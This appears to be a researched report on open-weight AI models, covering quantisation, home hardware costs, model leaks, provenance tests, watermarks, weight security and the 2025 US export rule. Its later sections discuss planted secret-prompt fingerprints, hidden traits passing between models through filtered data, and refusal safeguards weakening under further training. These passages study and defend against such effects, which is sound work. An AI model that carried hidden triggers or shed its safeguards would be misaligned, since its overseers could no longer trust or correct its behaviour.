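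Rounding to the nearest value is the simplest method and needs no test data. A more careful program first runs sample text through the model to find which weights affect the output most, then rounds those more accurately. It can also use different precisions for different parts of the network.

A developer can also prepare a model for rounding while training it. The network calculates with rounded weights, but the computer keeps a more precise copy of each weight and adjusts that copy, because most adjustments are too small to move a weight to the next rounded value and would otherwise be lost. The training procedure ignores the rounding step when it works out which way to adjust a weight, because rounding provides no useful signal about direction. Over many steps, the network settles on weights that still work well after rounding. DeepSeek used a similar approach to train V4.1-Flash with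 4-bit conversation memory, and reports only a marginal loss in performance.

### What a model loses at low precision

Unsloth compared its compressed files with DeepSeek's original by running both on the same text and measuring how often their top prediction for the next token matched. The table shows six of Unsloth's nine files. Bits per weight is the file size in bits, excluding the lookup table, divided by the main network's 552 billion parameters.

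| Unsloth's label | Whole file | Without lookup table | Bits per weight | Agreement on wiki1100 text | Agreement on long17k text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit (IQ1_S) | 233.0 GB | 122.4 GB | 1.8 | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| 2-bit (IQ2_XXS) | 300.5 GB | 165.3 GB | 2.4 | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K_XL) | 334.8 GB | 199.6 GB | 2.9 | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| 3-bit (IQ3_XXS) | 394.7 GB | 233.5 GB | 3.4 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
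| 4-bit (Q4_K_XL) | 500.7 GB | 297.9 GB | 4.3 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| 8-bit (Q8_K_XL) | 508.4 GB | 305.6 GB | 4.4 | 98.5% | 98.7% |

The 8-bit file is hardly bigger than the 4-bit one because both keep DeepSeek's 4-bit experts unchanged. Storing those experts at 8 bits would add no detail, since DeepSeek released them at 4 bits. Unsloth calls the 8-bit file lossless, but its output still differs from the original model's on 1.3 to 1.5% of tokens. This is probably because two programs do the arithmetic slightly differently, so the 4-bit file's real loss is very small.

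Below 3 bits the loss is much larger. With the smallest file, the model's choice of token differs from the original's about one time in seven on the long text. Over a solution of 8,793 tokens, R1's average, that would mean roughly 1,300 differences, compared with about 130 for the 4-bit file. Many are harmless, such as a choice between "so" and "therefore", and a reasoning model can notice and correct some of its mistakes. But an agent that deletes the wrong file may be unable to recover it.

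Agreement on single tokens therefore doesn't measure how often a compressed model finishes a long task. In Unsloth's test, both models also received the same text at every step, whereas in real use the compressed model continues from its own earlier output. Unsloth also makes the compressed files it tested. Its figures are good evidence that someone with about 305 GB of memory can run essentially the model that DeepSeek published. Someone with a 128 GB desktop, for which Unsloth suggests the smallest file, gets a noticeably different model, whose reliability as an agent needs separate testing.

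Some versions for smaller machines remove parts of the model. The version that FriendliAI lists keeps only 160 of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ones that the router relies on most. This reduces the model from 284 billion parameters to about 180 billion before any weights are rounded. Nobody retrained the model afterwards, and it may do worse on topics that depended on the deleted experts, in ways that a general test misses.

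Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF* offers the full 284-billion-parameter model in thirteen sizes from 70 to 162 GB. The developer synchopate claims in *llama-modchip* to run it in less than 59 GiB of memory (about 63 GB) without a graphics card, at 9 to 15 tokens per second. That speed figure does not measure the quality of the answers.

### Small models built for one card

Even if the same person could run both, a compressed 748-billion-parameter model and a small model designed for home use have different strengths. The larger model can store far more facts, which small distilled models tend to lose, but it needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory or heavy compression. A model with about 30 billion parameters fits entirely on one gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, so it runs quickly on a fairly ordinary PC.

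In an August 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open models able to run on one top gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

They began by working out the largest model that fits. They allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for weights at about 4 bits, 6.6 GiB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other needs. This gave a limit of about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost less than $2,500 at the time. (The first limit is slightly too low. Epoch AI counted the RTX 4090's memory as 22.4 GiB, but Axel Labs' film shows 24.0 GiB.)

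Somala and Emberson then took the best open models under these limits and the best models of any kind, and fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines, in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
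| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

In the 2025 data, some small models came close to matching earlier frontier models. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. By then xAI's Grok 4, a newer frontier model, had reached 87%.

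The four measures are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The main separate check is users' preferences, where the lag was longest. That lag was shrinking, because the small models' ratings rose by 125 points a year and the frontier models' by 80.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* supports this. It compared open models of every size on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but have much less opportunity to train on private ones. If small models have the same problem to a greater degree, their true lag could plausibly be about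 a year or more.

The tests in Epoch AI's study mostly involve short questions, so they don't show whether a small model can work through a long task as an agent. The distilled models in the previous section struggled with such tasks.

The estimate is now more than a year old. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, included no newer estimate for consumer hardware, although Epoch AI has updated the figure for open models of any size. Both small models and frontier models have improved since the estimate was made, so the lag could have grown or shrunk.

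Developers also claim more for their newer small models. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026. Meta says it can write code, use tools, carry out multi-step tasks and recover from its errors. Small models have been weak in these areas, so the claims need testing against current frontier models under equal conditions. At 4 bits, Muse Glimmer's weights take about 15 GB, similar to those of Google's Gemma 4 models.

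Epoch AI counted only models that fit completely on the card. It expected offloading to reduce the lag modestly and slow the output. Axel Labs' test suggests that the reduction can be larger for someone with enough ordinary memory, who can run some of the strongest open-weight models. That person's lag is then close to that of open models in general, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months for 2026.

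### Cost and the number of users

The server processor and half a terabyte of memory in Axel Labs' machine probably cost several times as much as the gaming card, so the price of memory matters more than the price of the card. Axel Labs plans to try cheaper systems with an older type of memory, according to Local Model Watch. For now, the closest published price is $9,450 for the lawyer's server, which runs the same model but depends on a supply of used data-centre cards.

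A small model needs much less memory. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a small office PC with four graphics cards attached that runs Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, at 285 tokens per second. The machine's 128 GB of graphics memory is several times what that model needs at 4 bits.

Running a large model can be expensive for a business even when it has the weights. Another Downing report, *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026), describes a firm that paid $13,200 a month for data-centre chips to run a DeepSeek model itself. That was double its bill for Anthropic's Claude, and the firm could not match DeepSeek's own price either. People who run large models themselves therefore often pay extra for privacy, or for access that no foreign company or government can withdraw.

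Big providers are cheaper partly because they serve many people at once. A data centre can read an expert's weights from memory once and use them for tokens in many conversations. A home machine with a single user reads the same weights for one token, or for a few with speculative decoding. Adding a second or third user helps less in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because their tokens often need different experts.

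Owners of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers have run into this limit. In *Optimizing DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single NVIDIA GB10/GX10 with DSpark speculative decoding*, a user reports 12.9 tokens per second for one conversation of 128,000 tokens. Three such conversations at once shared only 10.1 tokens per second, and two conversations of 850,000 tokens exhausted the memory. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, another user reports a steadier 22 tokens per second for each of three requests, but performance fluctuated badly with a fourth. A family or a very small office could share a machine like this if its members accepted slow responses.

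Long inputs are the other weak point, especially for agents, which repeatedly read files, web pages and the results of their own actions. Axel Labs' machine processed the engineering log at about 650 tokens per second. At that rate, an agent reading 10,000 new tokens per step would wait about 15 seconds each time, or 26 minutes over a hundred steps, not counting the time it spends writing.

A determined individual can still use the model. At 43 tokens per second, a machine running continuously would write about 3.7 million tokens a day, enough for roughly 420 solutions of the length R1 needed for competition problems. But a company with thousands of customers, or a state that wants to run thousands of agents at once, still needs a data centre, so total computing power remains a target for controls even when the weights are public.

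## The LLaMA leak and what can still be traced in a copied model

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google chose to publish the open-weight models described so far. In February 2023 Meta tried a more limited release for LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the full weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. About a week after the release, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as described in The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*.

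The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server, so Meta had no single copy to take down. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove material that gave access to the weights, but this had little effect on the people sharing the torrent.

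About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run a compressed, 4-bit version of the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In the same month, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned that model on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article notes the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy.

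A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu. It matched or beat the French company Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Hobbyists converted the compressed file back to a higher-precision format, fine-tuned it and merged it with other versions.

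### Marks on a weight file

An owner can try to connect a copy with the original in several ways. One is the file hash, a short code computed from every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Published checksums, such as those for DeepSeek's files, are hashes. Another is metadata, descriptive text stored in the file or next to it, such as the model's name, developer and licence. The licence sets the legal terms of use and may still bind people after its text has disappeared from the file, but someone who gets the model third-hand may never see it.

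The owner may also have a record of which accounts downloaded the file. If everyone received the same file, the record gives a list of suspects but doesn't show which of them leaked it. A separate watermark in each customer's copy could narrow the list to one.

The table follows a file through the changes that people commonly make to published models.

| Step | File hash | Metadata and licence text | Link to a download account | Resemblance to the original weights |
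|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same | Same | Possible if each recipient's copy was different | Complete |
| Format conversion | Different | Depends on the program | Only through a mark in the weights | Complete or almost complete |
| Quantisation | Different | Depends on the program | As above, but the mark may be weaker | Strong |
| Fine-tuning | Different | Whatever the new developer writes | As above | Strong |
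| Merging with a related model | Different | Whatever the new developer writes | As above | Strong |
| Distillation into another model | Different | Usually nothing from the teacher | None | None with the teacher, strong with the student's own starting model |

The first three marks can disappear even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A hash is useless after the first conversion, and the licence field contains whatever the last uploader typed. One developer posted a fine-tuned version of Miqu under a Creative Commons licence, although Mistral had never licensed the leaked model to the public.

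The resemblance between the weights lasts much longer. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured the overall size of a weight matrix in each layer by taking the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They then scored how closely these sizes rose and fell together across the layers of two models, with 1 being a perfect match. An Alibaba model compressed to 8 or 4 bits still scored 1.000 against the original, and a merged model scored 1.000 against its parents.

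They also tested one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It scored 0.999 against the Alibaba model DeepSeek had started from. Judged by its weights, the student is an Alibaba model, even though it learned its reasoning from R1. A government using this test to find copies of a controlled teacher would miss every student that a foreign developer had built on a different base.

### Why a model has no nationality of its own

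A model's weights contain no record of the country where they were produced. A weight of 0.12 is the same number whether it was computed in California or Hangzhou. A model's legal origin depends on who trained it and where, who received it, and on what terms. The record of these steps is a chain of custody, like the record police keep of who has handled a piece of evidence.

An authority can trace the weights from holder to holder as long as each one keeps records and has to answer to a court. Once someone posts the file anonymously, it no longer can. The legal duties may continue, though US law treats published weights differently from secret ones. But nobody can tell from a file on a home computer whether it came from an approved researcher or from the torrent. Legal origin then becomes unenforceable in practice, because the evidence needed to prove it no longer exists.

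Miqu shows how mixed a model's history can be even before that happens. An American company trained Llama 2, a French company trained it further, and a customer's employee released the result. The weights combine both companies' work but contain no record of when or where each part was done.

Even specialists can have incomplete records of a model's lineage. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) collected 22 open-weight models whose direct parents are publicly documented, to test a method for identifying a model's parent. It gave the documentation its top grade for only 15 of them. The researchers also hadn't recorded which revision of each model they downloaded, and chose not to guess afterwards.

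### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Weights can still show that two models are related. Provenance tests, which check for this, became widely known through an accusation against the Chinese company Huawei. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, which mattered because US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips. On 4 July an otherwise unknown group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had probably started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

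The alleged method was upcycling, which means turning an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights and training it further. Yoon and colleagues looked for traces of it in the attention matrices, the parts of each layer that determine how strongly each token influences the others. There are four kinds, called Q, K, V and O. The test works as follows:

1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of all the weights in its Q matrix, which measures how widely they are spread.
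2. List these values from the first layer to the last.
3. Subtract the list's average from each value and divide by the list's own standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve remains.
4. Do the same for the other model, stretching the shorter list if the models have different numbers of layers.
5. Compute the correlation between the two lists, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.
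6. Repeat for K, V and O.

Suppose a model with three layers has standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Step 3 turns these into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A second model with 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 gives the same three numbers, so the correlation is 1. Simple rescaling therefore doesn't affect the result, but two models can also match perfectly without sharing any weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the test reduces the millions of weights in each kind of matrix to 48 numbers.

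For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations averaged 0.927 (0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O). Yoon and colleagues reported that most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They found similar matches in the network's feed-forward layers. They also tested models known to derive from other models, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own, and the curves again looked alike.

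Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying in a statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a line in Huawei's published code that credited the copyright to Alibaba's Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Huawei replied that some of its code drew on open-source work, which it had labelled as the licences required. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* gives a similar account. The copyright line is weak evidence that the weights were copied, because a company can use another company's code to run a model that it trained itself.

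HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The paper is also careless in places, giving the training data for Huawei's Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in one section and 15 trillion in another.

More seriously, unrelated models can score just as high. Chen and colleagues applied the same statistic to 27 pairs of models from different organisations. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was for Meta's Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model. The two studies may not have combined the four correlations identically, so small differences between their scores mean little. Models often have similar curves because their developers use similar designs and training methods, and curves with only 48 points can easily match by chance.

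In the same experiments, every pair in which one model was a fine-tuned version of the other scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above 0.986. A cut-off of 0.99 would have classified all these pairs correctly and put Pangu among the unrelated models. But this doesn't clear Huawei, because none of the fine-tuned models had gone through upcycling and trillions of tokens of further training, which could well lower a derived model's score.

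The correlation therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove copying. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares 25 models, including Pangu, and lists Pangu's origin as unclear.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B lets others modify and redistribute the model, so the dispute was mainly about credit and honesty. A government trying to prove that a foreign company had built on a controlled model would face the same technical argument, with much more at stake and probably less cooperation from the company.

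### A stronger test and its error rate

Zhang and Goldstein developed a test that uses more of the information in the weights. It works because many different arrangements of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering a network's internal positions doesn't change its answers, as long as every layer uses the new order. Switching between these arrangements wouldn't reduce the model's errors, so training doesn't push it from one to another. The arrangement therefore comes largely from the random numbers training began with, and models derived from the original keep it.

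The test starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the tokens in its vocabulary. A program takes the tokens two models share and finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If the models are related, the rotation leaves nearly every position in the lists where it was, or only changes their order, whereas it mixes all the positions together if the models are unrelated.

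The program measures this with a number c, which is at most n, the number of positions in each embedding. For unrelated models, the chance of getting at least c for a given ordering is roughly exp(−c² ÷ 2). The program picks the best of all possible orderings, so the formula multiplies this chance by their number:

p = n! × exp(−c² ÷ 2)

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and p is an upper estimate of the probability that unrelated models would match this well.

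Zhang and Goldstein tried the test under difficult conditions. They took a small Qwen model with 896 positions, discarded its embeddings and retrained it with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which gives a p above 1 and so no evidence of a relationship. After 12.05 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9 because the rest of the network had brought the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. Since c² ÷ 2 is about 53,100 and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,200, p is about exp(−47,900), or 10 to the power of −20,800.

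Adding random noise ruined the model without defeating the test. When the noise was as large as the typical embedding value, two models scored about as well as guessing on a general knowledge test, but c was still above 99% of its maximum.

In another experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of starting numbers and two sets of text. The test matched the models that shared starting numbers and found no match between the others, even those trained on the same text. It therefore detects copied weights but would not detect distillation into a separate model.

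They also compared five tests on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships. Accuracy is the share of model pairs a test correctly classified as related or unrelated. The last column shows how many of the related pairs each test found when its cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Test | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
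| Gradient | How the model's errors would change its weights | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Activity inside the network on sample text | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Combinations of attention weights and embeddings | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | The statistic that HonestAGI applied to Pangu | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Zhang and Goldstein's test | 100% | 100% |

HonestAGI's statistic did very well here, which fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuned models score almost exactly 1. These figures don't show how the statistic would do on a case like Pangu. The researchers' own method got the perfect score, and they acknowledge that some deliberate disguises might escape it. A 1% false alarm rate is also high for a government screening many models, because it would produce about 100 false accusations among 10,000 unrelated models.

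Some tests produce false matches even between well-known models. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, the similarity measure used in REEF, consistently gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF's errors depended heavily on the sample text, and that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs for HuRef that made an unrelated Qwen model look like a copy of Llama 2. A court would therefore need someone other than the accuser to run the test, and the settings would have to be fixed in advance.

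At best, these tests show that two models share an ancestor. They can't show when or where the copying happened. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet determine which of two related models is closer to a third. An investigator would still need records to show who copied whom and whether the copy crossed a border illegally.

### Comparing behaviour

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model, so they have to compare its answers. They look for questions that only the original and its descendants are likely to answer in a particular way. Zhang and Goldstein describe a 2024 case in which users tested Llama3-V, a model that can read images, on rare ancient Chinese characters carved on bones. Llama3-V gave their modern equivalents, and so did MiniCPM, the Chinese model that Llama3-V's developers were accused of copying. Few developers would have trained a model to do this, so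 the shared ability was suspicious.

This kind of evidence depends on finding the right questions, and the best ones may come from data that only the original developer has. Ordinary questions are much less useful because models from different companies often give nearly identical answers to them. Telling a model's direct parent from its other relatives is harder still. *Beyond QA Matching* includes siblings, descendants and earlier ancestors among the 19 candidates for each model's parent because these are the most likely to be mistaken for it.

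An owner can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model, for instance by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply, the owner has evidence of copying and can collect it through an ordinary customer account. The fingerprint need not make the model worse. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after adding two such fingerprints, with 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Average scores rose by 4.9 and 4.0 percentage points. With so few questions, the gain may be partly luck, but there was no sign of a general loss.

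A planted fingerprint lasts only as long as the behaviour that carries it. Yoon and colleagues point out that long further training and changes to a model's structure can weaken or erase it. They were promoting a rival method, but the general point is widely accepted. The owner also has to plant the fingerprint before the leak and convince others that it was there from the start.

### Watermarks in a model's answers

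Another kind of watermark is in the text a model writes. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each position. The model slightly favours green tokens. A reader doesn't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green at each position, about 100 of the tokens in a 200-token ordinary text will be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five and a half standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 100 million ordinary texts would have that many by chance.

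A student model distilled from watermarked answers may learn to favour the same "green" tokens that the watermark favours, and the teacher model's owner can check the student's output for this preference. The preference is one of the few marks that can pass into a model with entirely different weights. Detection requires enough text from the student, which must also have been trained on enough watermarked answers.

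The trace is statistical, so anything that changes the model's choice of words can weaken it, including training on other data. Yoon and colleagues also mention spoofing, in which someone imitates a company's watermark to make the company look responsible for text it didn't produce. A faint watermark in a foreign model would therefore be better used with other evidence, such as the original model owner's records of suspicious customers.

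### What else a student can inherit

*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, found that a teacher model can also pass on traits that don't appear in its answers. The researchers told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers and trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model named that animal much more often than before the training.

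The effect appeared when teacher and student had started from the same or closely matched weights, and generally did not when they came from different model families. This makes sense if the number lists reflect small peculiarities of the teacher's weights. Learning to imitate the lists would then move a student with the same arrangement of weights towards the teacher, but would not do so for a student with a different arrangement.

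*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile even when teacher and student share a base model. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 number lists, varying the number of weights added by LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The trait, a preference for a particular animal, passed on best at a middle setting that differed between animals, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

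The results also depended on how the conversation began. One Qwen student learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard introduction as in training, up from 8.9% before training. When Nief and colleagues left the introduction out, the figure was only 12.9%.

An owner therefore can't rely on hidden traits to identify a stolen or distilled model. If a foreign developer trains a student from its own base model, the student probably won't pick up the traits. Hidden traits are more of a concern for a company that distils one of its models into another, since an unwanted trait could get through a filter that checks only the visible text.

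Refusals don't reliably identify a copied model either. Developers train models to turn down some requests, such as those for help with building weapons, but this behaviour is stored in the model's weights, and further training can weaken it even when the purpose is harmless. A distilled student learns to refuse only if its training data or its own base model taught it to. A government therefore can't assume that a model will keep its safeguards after leaving the country.

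### Stopping the file from leaving

A leaked file is hard to trace and impossible to recall, so most of the protection has to come before the leak. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and many disloyal insiders, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software through which staff and customers use the model.

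A limit on outbound data gives the owner more time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the machines that hold the weights can send out only 1 megabit per second. A thief could cut that to about 23 days by compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4, and the Miqu leak shows that people are willing to use a quantised file.

The limit must still let the model's answers out. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 700 people to each receive 43 tokens per second, the speed of Axel Labs' machine. That could be plenty for a model that a company uses only internally. A service with millions of users needs to send far more, and a thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic.

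Such a limit would also do little to stop distillation. The roughly 17 GB of text used to train R1's distilled models could pass through the same 1-megabit connection in about 38 hours.

Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, and Mistral had sent Miqu's to a customer, so no limit on either company's own network would have prevented the leaks. Once the weights were shared, anyone with access could leak them. An owner can avoid this risk by letting outsiders use the model only on the owner's servers, or on chips that decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the customer can't read. RAND recommends developing the second option, known as confidential computing, for AI chips. Customers could then run a model in their own data centre without being able to copy the weights, although they could still collect its answers.

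## The 2025 US export rule on model weights

RAND's advice on protecting weights was voluntary for AI companies. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to make similar precautions a legal condition for storing the most advanced American models abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the first US export control on model weights. Most of the document dealt with AI chips, but it also added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, the list of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence.

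The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how it would have worked in practice.

### What the rule controlled

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). BIS used training computation to estimate a model's ability, because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. It saw no point in a lower threshold, since weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected models above the threshold to lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, 10²⁶ was about twice the training computation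 of the most advanced models at the time. By that estimate, the control applied only to the next generation of models.

An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, including allies. BIS argued that even one diversion could do extreme harm, because a terrorist group that got the file might keep the model's full abilities permanently and nobody could stop further copying. If the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

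Six of the allies were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The other twelve were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Companies based in any of the 18 could receive weights without a licence under an exception. Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list.

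A company's home country mattered more than the location of its computers. A German company could store controlled weights in Brazil if the site was secure enough, but a Brazilian company could not store them in Germany without a licence that BIS would probably refuse. This exception never applied to sites in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. The rule was less strict about employees' nationality. Permanent employees of American and allied companies could work with the weights without the licence that a deemed export would otherwise require.

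The rule also applied 4E091 to the weights of closed models that foreign companies trained abroad, if the training exceeded the threshold and used advanced chips subject to US controls. A French company with such a model would have needed a US licence to send it to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning or quantising the model would not have removed this requirement. But weights carry no record of the chips used to train them, so US officials would have needed company records or informants to prove a violation.

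BIS also told American cloud companies to ask any foreign-owned customer renting computers to train such a model whether it planned to export the model.

### Conditions for storing weights abroad

Companies that used the exception had to keep the weights in data centres that met many security standards by January 2026. Independent assessors had to certify the sites every year. Each site needed round-the-clock guard patrols or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response, and its server rooms could not have windows. The operator had to vet staff, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used.

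The operator also had to determine how fast data needed to leave through each interface to the weights, and cap the flow at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months takes about half a megabit per second. Answers to a few hundred simultaneous users would exceed that rate, so most commercial sites would have been limited to narrow functions.

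These conditions would have made theft from a foreign data centre harder. But the rule did not require an American company that kept its weights at home to meet them, because it exported nothing.

The rule did not restrict access through apps and APIs either. BIS presented this as an advantage, because people around the world could go on using the strongest American models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also left distillation open to companies that could not receive the weights, at least until the owner noticed. (A US order of June 2026 did restrict foreign access, to two of Anthropic's models.)

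### Why the control shrank as open models improved

The rule did not cover published weights. It also did not cover models made by training a published model further, up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure described below, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It concluded that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, citing examples such as small companies building translation software and independent researchers studying safety.

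A second exclusion covered closed models that were weaker than the best open one. In effect, it replaced the fixed threshold with a movable one:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and C

C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. If C is 5 × 10²⁵, the threshold stays at 10²⁶, and exporting a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations requires a licence. If a better open model comes out and raises C to 3 × 10²⁶, 4E091 no longer covers that closed model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one for free.

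C could rise, but BIS specified that it should not fall when better methods made training more efficient, so that exporters could rely on the figure. National Law Review describes the result as a scale that rises with published models.

The control therefore applied only to models in the gap between the best open model and the frontier. Closed developers could widen the gap by training larger models, but each advance in open models released some closed models from control. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in 2026. If C had followed the same pattern, a new closed model would have stayed under control for only a few months.

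The best open model could be foreign, so a Chinese company that published a strong enough model would have loosened US controls on American models, even if it had distilled that model from an American one.

Measuring C would also have been difficult. The rule compared models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but Epoch AI found that open models come closer to the frontier on public test questions than on private ones. A score based mainly on public tests would have overstated the ability of open models and exempted closed ones from control too early. Exporters could rely on any guidance the government published or ask BIS to classify a particular model.

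### Publication, encryption and free speech

The publication exclusion, which applies to anything the public can get and freely pass on, is older than the current generation of AI. It exists partly because a licence requirement can't recover information that is already public. The other reason is constitutional, since requiring a licence to publish makes speech depend on the government's permission.

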